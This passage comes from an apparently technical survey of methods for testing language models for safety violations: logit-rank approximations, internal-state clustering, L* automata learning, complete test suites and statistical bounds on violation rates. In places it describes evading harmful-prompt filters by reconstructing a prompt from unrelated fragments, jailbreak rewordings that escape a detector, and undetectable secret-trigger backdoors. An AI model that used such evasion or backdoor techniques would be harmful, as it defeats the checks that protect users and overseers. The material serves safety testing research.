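If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, a fixed rank is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the table grows, but if it is below 0.5, the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. The trained models are only slightly above 0.5. With an exponent of 0.536 and an unlimited table, the relative error of the best rank-$r$ approximation shrinks like $r^{-0.036}$, so halving it would take about 200 million times as many dimensions. Golowich and colleagues find the exponent essentially unchanged across table sizes, but they also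 note that it tends to fall slightly as tables grow, and a small further drop would take it below 0.5.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports a similarly slow improvement with a different measure of error. The experiment used OLMo2-1b with 4,000 prompts and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. The paper's theorem about learning such models requires the error to fall much faster.

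The approximation errors in that paper are averages over text that the model is likely to produce. A jailbreak may be very unlikely text, so an approximation can be badly wrong about it even when the average error is small. A tester looking for rare failures can't assume that a small average error means the approximation is accurate on them.

The low rank still reflects something the models learned. A transformer computes its next-token scores from a single vector, so the rank of the table for one token ahead can't exceed that vector's length. This limit doesn't apply once the columns include longer continuations. In OLMo-1b, the structure appeared early in training.

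### Building one prompt's behaviour from others

If a table has low rank, each prompt's row is approximately a combination of other prompts' rows. In the first of these papers, Golowich and colleagues used this to continue a prompt without running the model on it during generation. They picked 50 target prompts from Wikipedia and 40,000 other fragments, and looked for a weight $v_h$ for each fragment $h$ such that

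$$L[z \mid h_{\text{target}}f] \approx \sum_h v_h\, L[z \mid hf]$$

At each step, they appended the text generated so far to each of the 40,000 fragments, ran OLMo-1b on them, combined its outputs using these weights, and drew the next token.

The continuations, each 15 tokens long, were generally coherent. The method still worked, though less well, after the researchers shuffled the tokens among all the fragments, turning them into nonsense. One combination of these nonsense fragments continued the start of an encyclopedia entry on an Oklahoma radio station with text about a station that broadcasts to Tulsa. With both the original and the shuffled fragments, the method's predictions were closer to the model's own than were those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model limited to the last five tokens.

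Golowich and colleagues suggest that someone could use this to get past filters that block harmful prompts, since the model would see only unrelated text. They haven't shown a complete attack. To find the weights, they had to run the model on the target prompt followed by many continuations, and a filter could have blocked those runs. They expect a different model could supply the weights, but leave this for later work.

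Low rank means a tester has to calculate other prompts' behaviour from several representatives, and a pass for one prompt doesn't carry over to the rest. Suppose the next token can only start a refusal or a compliant answer, and the model complies with probability 0.01 after one prompt. If another prompt's row is −1 times the first one's, the two rows together have rank 1, but the log-odds change sign and the model complies with probability 0.99 after the second prompt.

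A model with low rank can also have a huge number of classes that differ in important ways. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has logit rank at most $d$ at every position exactly when it can be reproduced by a simple recurrent model whose state is a list of $d$ numbers. For each token, the recurrent model multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the token and possibly the position. With a state of $n+1$ numbers, it can write $n$ random bits and then repeat them almost without error. For 30 bits, that means 31 numbers and about a billion classes, since each string of bits requires a different copy. A tester could calculate the results for the other prompts from 31 well-chosen ones only if the rank were exact and the weights for each new prompt were known.

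Calculating a result this way also takes far more computation than testing the target prompt directly. Each 15-token continuation in the experiment took 600,000 runs of the model, one for each fragment at each step, whereas a direct test takes 15. Low rank may be more useful for choosing varied tests, by picking prompts whose rows are far from any combination of the rows already tested.

### Clusters of internal states

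Another approach is to group the vectors inside a model and treat each group as a state. Wei, Wu and Sun (2026) do this in *ReGA* to detect harmful prompts and conversations. They ran each of six open models with about 7 billion parameters on 640 texts (512 safe and 128 harmful) and recorded vectors from the middle layer. They reduced each vector to the eight directions in which the texts varied most, then grouped the results into 32 clusters using a standard method.

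Each cluster's score is the share of its texts that were safe. The system also records how often safe texts move from one cluster to another as the model reads them token by token. To judge a new text, it adds the scores of the last three clusters and the frequencies of the moves between them. A low total suggests the text is harmful.

On new texts from the same two datasets, ReGA gave a randomly chosen safe prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmful one 97.5% of the time, and 98.5% for conversations. On other datasets, it recognised 87% of harmful texts and 97% of ordinary ones. The results were much worse for harmful requests that had been reworded to get past a model's refusals:

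| Type of rewording | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Technical terms | 40% |
| Misspellings | 40% |
| Role-playing | 48% |
| Varied jailbreaks from a public collection | 14% |
| Average | 35% |

These figures use the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the original 640 texts. With a threshold chosen to avoid rejecting safe texts, the average was 27%. Some reworded requests may have lost their harmful intent, as happened in Moshood and colleagues' tests, but probably too few to explain so large a drop. If a tester puts a harmful request and its rewordings in one specification class, ReGA's clusters often split that class.

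The clusters also describe the kind of text a model is reading, not how it will respond. Wei and colleagues labelled the texts as safe or harmful in advance, so a cluster could contain both harmful requests that the model refuses and ones that it grants.

One text in a cluster can stand for the others in later turns only if the clusters form a congruence, meaning that adding the same token to any two texts in a cluster always takes them to the same next cluster. ReGA's table of moves can't show whether this holds, because Wei and colleagues combined all tokens to deal with the large vocabulary. With 32 clusters and 100,000 tokens, a table that kept the tokens separate would have 3.2 million combinations of cluster and token to fill in from a few hundred texts.

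In one of their examples, the model Vicuna read a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. As it read, its state moved from a cluster where 92% of the texts were safe to one where 12% were. Among safe texts, that move had a probability of about 1%. The table doesn't show whether the same words would have moved every text in the first cluster or only some of them.

A tester can check this by taking several texts from one cluster, appending the same words to each, and seeing which clusters the extended texts fall in. If they fall in different clusters, the original cluster was too coarse, and the tester can split it and repeat the check, as in partition refinement. If they fall in the same cluster, other words may still separate them.

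## Learning the classes by queries and confirming them by tests

The check on ReGA's clusters starts with existing groups, but a tester can also find a model's classes from scratch, just by sending it prompts. The best-known method for this is L\*, which Dana Angluin introduced in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987). L\* finds the smallest finite automaton for a regular language without looking inside the system that defines the language.

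The tester needs answers to two kinds of question. In a membership query, the tester asks whether a particular string is in the language. For the toy assistant, the tester finds out by holding one conversation and noting whether the assistant complies. In an equivalence query, the tester asks whether a proposed automaton is right about every string. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a string the automaton gets wrong. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) describes the task as a game in which a learner tries to identify the language with as few questions as possible.

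### Filling in the observation table

The tester writes the answers in an observation table, which is a small part of the Hankel matrix. Its rows are prompts and its columns are continuations. The upper part of the table holds the prompts from which the tester will build the automaton's states, and the lower part holds each of those prompts with one more symbol added. Before proposing an automaton, the tester makes sure that the table meets two conditions:

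- The table is closed if every row in the lower part also appears in the upper part. If a lower row is new, the tester moves its prompt to the upper part and adds that prompt's one-symbol extensions below.
- The table is consistent if any two upper prompts with the same row still have the same row after the tester adds the same symbol to both. If adding $\sigma$ makes them differ in column $s$, then $\sigma s$ is a distinguishing continuation for the original prompts, and the tester adds it as a new column.

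If the table is closed, every transition leads to a known state. If it is consistent, the destination doesn't depend on which prompt represents the state, as with a congruence.

Suppose a tester applies L\* to the three-insistence assistant without knowing how it works.

1. The upper part starts with the empty conversation, the lower part with i and o, and the only column is the empty continuation. The assistant refuses in all three cases, so every cell is 0. The table is closed and consistent, and the tester proposes an automaton with one state that always refuses.
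2. The equivalence query returns a counterexample, say iii. The tester adds i, ii and iii to the upper part and their extensions to the lower part.
3. The empty conversation, i and ii all have the row 0. But adding an i to ii brings compliance, while adding an i to i doesn't. The table is inconsistent, so the tester adds the column i.
4. The empty conversation and i still share the row 00. After another i their rows are 00 and 01, which differ in column i, so the tester adds the column ii.

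The table is now closed and consistent:

| Part | Prompt | (nothing) | i | ii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | i | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Upper | ii | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper | iii | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | io | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | iio | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | iiio | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | iiii | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The upper part has four different rows, so the new automaton has four states. The first column shows which of them comply. The lower part supplies the remaining transitions. For example, io has the same row as i, so an o in the state for i leaves the automaton in that state. The second equivalence query finds no counterexample, so the tester stops. The table has 27 cells but needed only 19 different conversations, because "i" followed by "ii" is the same conversation as "iii" followed by nothing.

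The table was always closed in this run. If the tester had started with all three columns, the table would not have been closed at the start, because the row for i is 001 and the only upper row would have been 000.

Any two prompts with different rows are in different Nerode classes, so an automaton built this way never has more states than the language has classes. Carrasco and colleagues prove, for a more general version of L\*, that each counterexample adds at least one state to the next automaton. If there are $n$ classes, the tester therefore finds at most $n-1$ counterexamples.

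### Why equal rows prove less than different rows

One distinguishing continuation proves that two prompts are not equivalent, but equal rows show only that the tester hasn't found one yet. Suppose a second assistant behaves like the first, except that it also complies if the user's first thousand turns are all o. Its table would be identical in all 27 cells, yet the empty conversation and o are no longer equivalent, because adding 999 more o's makes the assistant comply after o but not after the empty conversation.

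The same trick works against any finite set of continuations, so no such set can prove two prompts equivalent without a further assumption.

The tester can confirm the classes by knowing a limit on their number. Suppose the assistant has at most four. The three columns already sort prompts into four groups, and the Nerode equivalence can't split any of these without exceeding four classes. Two prompts that agree in those columns must then agree after every continuation. Carrasco and colleagues prove that this holds for language models too. If a set of continuations sorts prompts into as many groups as the model has classes, no other continuation can split those groups.

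### The version for language models

In Carrasco and colleagues' version of L\*, each cell contains the model's whole next-token distribution after the joined text. The tester chooses an equivalence relation on distributions, such as sharing the same top token, and treats two rows as equal if their distributions are equivalent in every column. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. If the model has finitely many classes under the chosen relation, the procedure terminates and returns a machine with one state per class.

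A similarity threshold gives no such guarantee, so a tester who wants a machine that stays close to the model on every token should use quantised equivalence with narrow enough intervals.

If the model has infinitely many classes, the tester may keep getting counterexamples forever. Mayr and colleagues therefore limit the running time, the number of states and the length of queries. If the learner reaches a limit before finding where some transition leads, it sends that transition to a state marked "unknown".

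They also replace the table with a tree, so that the learner doesn't have to try every continuation on every prompt. For the toy assistant, a tester first looks at the reply to the prompt alone. If the assistant complies, the prompt belongs with iii. Otherwise the tester adds an i, and if the assistant then complies, the prompt belongs with ii. The tester needs to try adding ii only if the assistant still refuses, to separate prompts with one i from prompts with none.

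A large vocabulary is a bigger problem, because each upper prompt needs an extension for every token. If the toy assistant read 100,000 different tokens instead of two symbols, a table with four upper prompts and three columns would have about 1.2 million cells, although the automaton would still have only four states. A newer algorithm called L# has the same difficulty. According to *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026), its number of queries is of the order of

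$$kn^2 + n\log m$$

where $k$ is the number of input symbols, $n$ the number of states and $m$ the length of the longest counterexample. For 100,000 tokens and 1,000 states, the first term is $10^{11}$.

These algorithms also assume that the same query always gets the same answer. A busy server may give different answers to the same query, and the learner may then create a state for a difference that isn't real. The tester should repeat a query before accepting a new state that depends on it.

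### Replacing the equivalence query with a sample

A program can answer an equivalence query if the target is a finite automaton whose states and transitions it can read. Nobody can answer one for a real language model, because justifying a "yes" would require knowing how the model behaves on every possible text. No general procedure can establish this for models with unbounded context, and a bounded context window still allows far too many texts to check.

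Mayr and colleagues replace the query with a random sample. They draw strings from some distribution $D$ and compare the machine with the model after each one. If they find a disagreement, it becomes the counterexample. If they find none, they accept the machine. Following Angluin, they make the sample for the $i$-th equivalence query contain at least

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(i\ln 2 - \ln\delta\right)$$

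strings. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that is 74 strings for the first query and 1,447 for the hundredth.

Suppose the machine is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the strings in $D$. The probability that a sample of $N$ strings contains none of the errors is below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. With the sample size above, this is at most $\delta/2^i$. Adding these bounds over all rounds shows that the chance of ever accepting such a machine is at most $\delta$. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that an accepted machine is wrong on no more than 5% of strings from $D$. Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee probably approximately correct.

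The guarantee depends heavily on $D$. Mayr and colleagues sampled from their networks' training data, which is reasonable if the machine is meant to describe ordinary use. But the 5% of strings on which the machine may be wrong could include every jailbreak. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to one in a million takes about 3.7 million strings for the first query alone, and no sample size helps with prompts that $D$ never produces. The guarantee also doesn't establish that two prompts in the same state are equivalent, because they may differ after a continuation that rarely occurs in $D$.

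*Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) uses strings generated by the model. The language to be learned is the set of all texts the model can generate when the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, and the learner can have the model continue any prefix. The guarantee therefore applies to text the model would write. This is useful for testing whether a model generating text on its own can produce malformed output, but users' prompts come from a different distribution.

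### A secret that queries can't find

Suppose an assistant refuses every forbidden request unless the conversation opens with a secret string of $n$ tokens, after which it complies with everything. Like a combination lock, it gives no sign of partial success. With a vocabulary of $k$ tokens, there are $k^n$ possible secrets. Each conversation tests only the one formed by its first $n$ tokens, so a refusal rules out only that string.

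A model can have few Nerode classes and still be hard to test. With a 20-token secret and a vocabulary of 100,000, the assistant has only 22 classes: one for each number of correct tokens from 0 to 19, one for conversations that have opened with the whole secret, and one for conversations that already contain a wrong token. But in the worst case, the tester needs about $k^n$ queries to find the secret or establish that there isn't one, which here is $10^{100}$.

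An equivalence query on an automaton that always refuses would immediately return a counterexample beginning with the secret. L\* needs few membership queries for such an assistant only because the equivalence query finds the secret. A random sample from $D$ can replace that query only if the secret is reasonably likely in $D$.

More informative answers can also help. Suppose each answer listed the next tokens that could still lead to compliance. Each query would then reveal the next token of the secret, so 20 queries would be enough. Bhattamishra and colleagues study queries that return this kind of information for every prefix of the queried string. They find that this information makes some classes of automata easy to learn, but that for others, no learner using only such queries can identify the automaton in polynomial time. A tester of a chat assistant doesn't have these answers anyway,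 because they depend on everything that could happen later in the conversation.

Theoretical work on undetectable backdoors shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a trigger in some machine-learning models, and no efficient tester can detect it by querying the model.

### Complete test suites

Engineers who test finite-state systems can replace the equivalence query with a finite list of tests if they know a limit on the number of states. The tester has a reference automaton with $n$ states, such as a specification or an automaton proposed by L\*, and wants to know whether the real system behaves the same way. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2026) defines a test suite as complete if a system passes it exactly when the system conforms to the reference. Completeness always depends on an assumption about which faulty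 systems are possible.

In the 1970s, Vasilevskii and Chow independently developed such a suite, now known as the W-method, for systems with at most $m$ distinguishable states, where $m$ is at least $n$. Each test has three parts:

1. a prompt that takes the reference to one of its $n$ states;
2. any string of up to $m-n+1$ symbols;
3. a continuation from a set $W$ that separates every pair of states in the reference.

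The middle part must reach any states that the reference lacks. If the system gives the right responses to the continuations in $W$ after each of the $n$ prompts, those prompts lead to $n$ different states, which leaves at most $m-n$ others. While any state remains unvisited, at least one unvisited state is one symbol away from a visited one. Strings of up to $m-n$ symbols after these prompts therefore reach every state, and one more symbol checks every transition.

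For the toy assistant, $n$ is 4 and $W$ can be the three columns of the observation table. If $m$ is also 4, the middle part has at most one symbol and the tests are exactly the cells of the finished table, so a tester who knows that the assistant has at most four classes doesn't need the second equivalence query. If $m$ is 5, there are $4 \times 7 \times 3 = 84$ tests, some of them repeats, and if $m$ is 10, there are 3,060.

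For an alphabet of $k$ symbols, the size of the suite grows in proportion to

$$k^{m-n+1}$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this factor becomes impractical almost immediately:

| Extra states allowed ($m-n$) | Strings of length $m-n+1$ | Time at a billion strings a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^5$ | 0.0001 seconds |
| 1 | $10^{10}$ | 10 seconds |
| 2 | $10^{15}$ | 12 days |
| 3 | $10^{20}$ | 3,200 years |

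The tester must also multiply these numbers by the number of states in the reference and the number of continuations in $W$.

The combination lock shows that a complete suite can't avoid this kind of growth. A reference that always refuses has one state, and an assistant with a 20-token secret has 22, so the factor is $10^{110}$. A tester who allowed for only two extra states could run the whole suite, see only refusals and miss the secret.

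An engineer may be able to derive $m$ from the code of ordinary software. For a language model with a context window of 100,000 tokens, the only general limit is the number of possible windows, about $10^{500{,}000}$. A tester could choose a smaller $m$, but the suite would prove equivalence only if that guess were right.

### Grouping inputs before testing

A suite becomes much smaller if many inputs always have the same effect. Huang and Peleska extend complete testing to symbolic machines, whose transitions carry conditions called guards, such as "the input is at most 0", instead of single symbols. Each transition also has a rule for calculating the output from the input. There may be infinitely many inputs, but the tester needs only a finite set of representatives that meets two requirements:

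- If some input satisfies two guards at once, the set contains such an input.
- If two output rules can give different results for inputs that satisfy both guards, the set contains an input that shows the difference.

The same requirements apply to each guard by itself.

In one of Huang and Peleska's examples, the inputs are whole numbers and the six guards are at most 0, above 0, even, odd, strictly between −10 and 10, and outside that range. The five output rules return 0, $x$, $x^2$, $2x$ and $x+1$. Four inputs, −11, −2, 7 and 14, meet all the requirements. The input 2 would not separate all the rules, since $x^2$ and $2x$ are both 4 there. Four inputs is far fewer than the 210 representatives that the general formula allows in the worst case for six guards and five rules.

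Two machines that behave the same on every sequence of representatives provably behave the same on every sequence of inputs. A tester can therefore use the W-method with just the four representatives as the alphabet. Allowing three extra states then gives a factor of $4^4 = 256$. An L\*-style learner can use the same representatives, with complete tests in place of equivalence queries.

The theorem requires a reliable way to reset the system before each test, a limit on the number of its states, and finite lists of possible guards and output rules. The lists used for learning come from analysing the program's branching conditions, but a transformer's code paths contain no such conditions.

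A tester can still propose guards, such as the toy assistant's i and o. If the assistant treats all the messages in each group alike, two representatives are enough. For a real model, each guard is a specification class. The proof no longer applies if a change of wording within a guard turns a refusal into compliance, as sometimes happened in Moshood and colleagues' tests. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) presents an algorithm that learns the conditions on inputs as well as the states, so the tester needn't supply the guards, but the target must still be a finite machine.

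### Automata learned from language models

The clearest successes involve small transformers trained on artificial languages. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on 11 regular languages whose automata have between 2 and 86 states. The largest automaton accepts strings of correctly matched brackets of four types, nested at most three deep. With about 100 example strings, their extension of L\* recovered automata that predicted almost perfectly where a string could end and which symbols could come next.

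The method also revealed faults in imperfectly trained models. An automaton needs only two states to recognize strings with an odd number of 1s, but the one learned from a model trained on this language was much larger. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared it with the correct automaton and found wrong strings that the model could generate, even though every string they had sampled from the model was correct. But the automata for poorly trained models typically had thousands of states, and the algorithm became slow after finding about 1,000. They also name large vocabularies as an obstacle to using the method on practical language models.

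Mayr and colleagues learned machines from two recurrent networks. One had trained on short DNA sequences, written with four letters, and the other on log files from a data-storage system, with 29 kinds of event. The number of states depended strongly on how they compared distributions:

| Training data | Comparison | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | ten intervals | 811 | passed the sampled query |
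| DNA | ranking | 299 | passed the sampled query |
| DNA | top token | 79 | passed the sampled query |
| Logs | three intervals | 660 | 3% error |
| Logs | top three tokens | 1,616 | 23% error |
| Logs | five intervals | 3,014 | 80% error |
| Logs | ten intervals | 7,289 | 62% error |

The error is the share of 1,000 test logs after which the machine and the network gave distributions that weren't equivalent. None of the runs on log files finished within the limit of 10,000 seconds, so those machines are incomplete. The DNA runs finished, but the sequences are only six letters long. There are just 4,096 sequences of that length, so a machine with 811 states is a modest saving.

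Mayr and colleagues also studied two transformers that read malicious web requests one character at a time, with an alphabet of 256. Learning either one separately still gave a high error after 12,000 seconds. To compare the two, they applied the learner to a function defined only where both models had the same top character. Within a minute, it showed that the models differed even on the empty string, which was enough to show that they were not equivalent.

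In *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) studied a larger model, GPT-2 (2019), by using an automaton to restrict which tokens it could write at each step. Their learner ignores texts that these restrictions make impossible. On randomly generated machines with 1,000 states, this made it about 24 times as fast as the standard version.

In one experiment, researchers restricted GPT-2 to writing numbers between 0 and 1, one digit at a time. After 30 seconds of learning, they drew 10,000 numbers from the learned machine and 10,000 from GPT-2. Statistical tests found no difference in the numbers or their lengths. They then allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens and gave the learner 300 seconds. The two samples still matched when grouped by first digit, but finer comparisons showed clear differences. The paper gives no state counts for these machines.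 Even the larger alphabet is only about a hundredth the size of a 100,000-token vocabulary. The first experiment also shows only close agreement on typical output, which is weaker than equivalence after every string.

The same paper shows that the result can depend on how software divides text into tokens. GPT-2's two most likely fields after "The man was trained in" were medicine and engineering when a space was attached to the start of each word, but art and math when it wasn't. Two prompts that look the same to a user can therefore reach the model as different strings, so a tester who learns an automaton has to use the same tokenisation as the product.

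*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses no queries. It builds small state machines from records of AI agents' actions, based on which steps directly followed which. Building one takes milliseconds, and the machines help to predict an agent's next step and to stop runs that are likely to fail. But a record contains only the continuation that happened, so when two histories share a state, nobody has checked whether the agent would respond the same way if both continued with the same text. A tester who wants to use one history in place of the other still has to try some continuations on both.

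## Testing a class by sampling its members

A tester who can't establish a model's exact classes can still propose a class, such as a specification class of rewordings, and sample responses to its members. The tester must then judge from limited samples whether the members' violation rates (their elicitation probabilities for violations) are similar and whether they are low.

### Comparing two prompts

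Suppose a model never commits a violation after one prompt and does so 1% of the time after another. If a tester draws 50 responses to each, there is a 60.5% chance that all 100 are clean. A standard two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that the two rates are equal,

$$H_0: p_1 = p_2$$

and rejects it only if the samples would be very unlikely under equal rates. With 100 clean responses, the tester can't reject it. Failing to find a difference therefore doesn't show that two prompts are equivalent, because the sample may just have been too small.

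Large samples cause the opposite problem. If the argument from injectivity is right, two different prompts almost never have exactly the same output distribution, so enough samples will expose some difference between nearly any pair. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great, writing "RA Fisher" in one prompt and "R.A. Fisher" in the other. Across 168,700 responses to each prompt, 87.0% were yes for the first and 94.8% for the second. (One of their captions also gives the second question a slightly different ending, so the periods may not account for the whole gap.) About 210 responses to each prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large. Detecting a gap of 0.1 percentage points near the same rates, with the same chance, would take about 1.4 million responses to each.

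To avoid both problems, a tester can choose a margin $\Delta$, the smallest difference that would matter, and make the difference the null hypothesis:

$$H_0: |p_1 - p_2| \ge \Delta$$

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against a difference of $\Delta$ or more and one against a difference of $-\Delta$ or less. The tester declares the prompts equivalent only if both tests reject. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

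Suppose both prompts have a violation rate of 5% and the margin is 2 percentage points. With 100 responses to each, the interval extends about 5 points either side of the estimate, so the tester can't declare the prompts equivalent. The small sample leaves the question open instead of making the prompts look equivalent. With about 2,000 responses to each, the tester has an 80% chance of declaring equivalence.

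The margin has to suit the rates. With a margin of 0.01, rates of 0.0001 and 0.009 count as equivalent, although the second prompt fails 90 times as often. A tester could instead require that neither rate be more than twice the other. But even if the two rates are equal, the tester needs about 36 violations from each prompt for an 80% chance of confirming this. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about 360,000 responses to each prompt. Closeness within a margin is also only a tolerance relation, which need not be transitive, so confirming it for neighbouring pairs doesn't establish it for a whole class.

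### Allowing for harmless rewording

Acharyya and colleagues don't use a fixed margin. The tester lists rewordings of a prompt that shouldn't matter, and the null hypothesis is that a new prompt's rate $p'$ lies in the range $[a, b]$ between the lowest and highest rates of those rewordings. The tester samples $m$ of the rewordings, draws $r$ responses to each and to the new prompt, and finds the smallest gap between the estimated rates:

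$$T = \min_{j} |\hat p_j - \hat p'|$$

If $T$ is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the new prompt differs from every sampled rewording and the tester rejects the null hypothesis. Sampling more rewordings covers the range better but also makes it more likely that one estimate lands near $\hat p'$ by chance. The tester therefore estimates the range from a small pilot sample, then chooses $m$, $r$ and $\varepsilon$ to detect real differences as often as possible within a fixed budget and a limit on false alarms.

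In the experiment, the rewordings varied Fisher's title, the form of his name, the verb, and whether he was a "statistician" or a "biostatistician". The test greatly reduced false alarms about the dots in "R.A.". It also detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with a large enough budget of responses, a change to "geneticist". In one run with a budget of 5 million responses, the procedure set the number of rewordings at 26, the number of responses to each at 192,307, and the threshold at 0.085. Generating about 20 million responses for the whole experiment took 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $200.

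The guarantee on false alarms assumes that the rates are spread evenly over the range, which Acharyya and colleagues' own data contradict. It also requires $\varepsilon$ to be smaller than both $a$ and $1-b$. In the run just described, the estimated range was 0.898 to 1, so $1-b$ is 0 and no positive $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In safety testing, the difficulty is that $a$ can be very small. If the safest rewording has a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0001, and the published bound is uninformative until the tester has drawn more than two billion responses to each rewording.

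The null hypothesis is still no difference, so failing to reject it doesn't prove equivalence here either. If the model complies half the time with one of the listed rewordings, a new prompt that gets compliance half the time will pass. The test can find a prompt that is unusual for its class, but a prompt can pass even when the whole class is unsafe.

### What a clean sample shows about one prompt

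If a representative has violation rate $p$, the chance of no violations in $n$ independent responses is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is a 95% upper bound on the rate:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of $n$ responses is a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so 100 responses limit the rate to about 3%, and limiting it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which raises the bound to about $3.7/n$ because it reserves half of the permitted error for the lower end. A tester who wants to be 95% confident in the bounds for 1,000 representatives at once needs to use about $9.9/n$ for each, where $n$ is the number of responses per representative.

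These numbers matter because many prompts that look safe have small positive rates. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without jailbreaks. They compared a single response, made by always picking the most likely token, with 10,000 sampled responses:

| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
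|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided which responses were harmful, and the last column is sensitive to its mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one clean response in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe prompts will get at least one flag in 10,000 samples. The figure for Olmo shows that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's responses. Some of the rarest violations in the table may still be errors.

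Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They alter the model to make harmful responses more likely, by adding to its internal activity a vector that separates unsafe examples from safe ones. They then draw $k$ responses $x_i$ from the altered model and weight each by how much likelier or less likely the original was to produce it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

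Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities under the original and altered models, and $h$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose the only violating response has probability 0.0001 under the original model and 0.5 under the altered one. About half the samples will be that response, each with weight 0.0002, so the average is about 0.0001.

In Angell and colleagues' tests, the method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. However, the tester needs access to the model's weights, and the result is an estimate rather than an upper bound. The estimate will usually be too low if the altered model hardly ever produces some kind of violation that the original produces.

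### Searching the tree of responses

Someone with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate part of the violation rate directly. All possible responses to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token. Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for violations. They assume that later text can't undo a violation, so when they find a partial response that contains one, they add its whole probability to a total. This total never exceeds the true violation rate, because the counted branches don't overlap.

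The search favours likely branches whose internal states point in a direction associated with harmful text. If the direction is badly chosen, the search may find few violations, but the lower bound is still valid.

One experiment prompted Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank, at temperature 0.4 and with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. That was enough for about 35 ordinary samples. None were harmful, which gave a 95% interval from 0 to 0.1 for the probability of a harmful answer. The search raised the lower end to about 1 in 750,000. This proved that the model could give an answer that met the harm check's definition of harmful. The upper end still came from ordinary sampling, and was about 75,000 times higher than the lower end. In several other experiments, the check was a short list of words, so even a harmless mention of one would count as harmful. Each experiment covered several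 settings and took about an hour on a powerful graphics processor.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that a lower bound on violations can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Their method gives both a lower and an upper bound. It always expands the most likely unfinished response and tracks the total probability of finished responses that pass, finished responses that fail, and everything still unresolved. If these totals are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the violation rate must lie between 0.1 and 0.4. In tests of privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text on five open models, the method certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based verifier did, with fewer runs of the model.

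Certifying a very low rate is much harder, because the tester has to account for nearly all the probability. Suppose the most likely token has probability 0.9 at every step. Then no 100-token response has a probability above 0.000027, so a tester who wants to limit the violation rate to 1 in 100,000 must classify more than 37,000 responses. For 200-token responses, the number is about 1.4 billion. Plain sampling gives the same limit after about 300,000 responses of any length without a violation, though only with 95% confidence.

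Bounded model checking prunes the tree of possible outputs before searching it. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a chosen number or a chosen total probability, and group all other tokens into a single "rest" state. A program then calculates the exact probability of an event in the pruned tree. For five tokens of Mistral-7B's output after "The player won because", they kept at most 15 tokens per step, or fewer if those reached 80% of the probability. The pruned tree had 255,085 states and took about 13 hours to build and check. The probability of text that leaned towards men was 0.0365.

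This number is exact only for the pruned tree. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, 33% remains after five steps, so the true figure could be from about 0.04 to 0.7. Bounded checking is therefore most useful for very short outputs, such as a single-word verdict or the opening of a refusal, where the tester can keep nearly all of the probability.

### Random tests and tests from each class

Bounds on one representative leave open what the other members do. For simplicity, suppose for now that each prompt simply passes or fails. If a share $\theta$ of all prompts fails, $n$ random tests find at least one failure with probability

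$$P_{\text{random}} = 1 - (1-\theta)^n$$

If the tester divides the prompts into classes with failure shares $\theta_i$ and draws $n_i$ tests from each, the probability is

$$P_{\text{partition}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$$

Take 1,000 prompts of which 8 fail, and a tester who can afford two tests. The tester has divided the prompts into a class of 10 and a class of 990, and tests one prompt from each:

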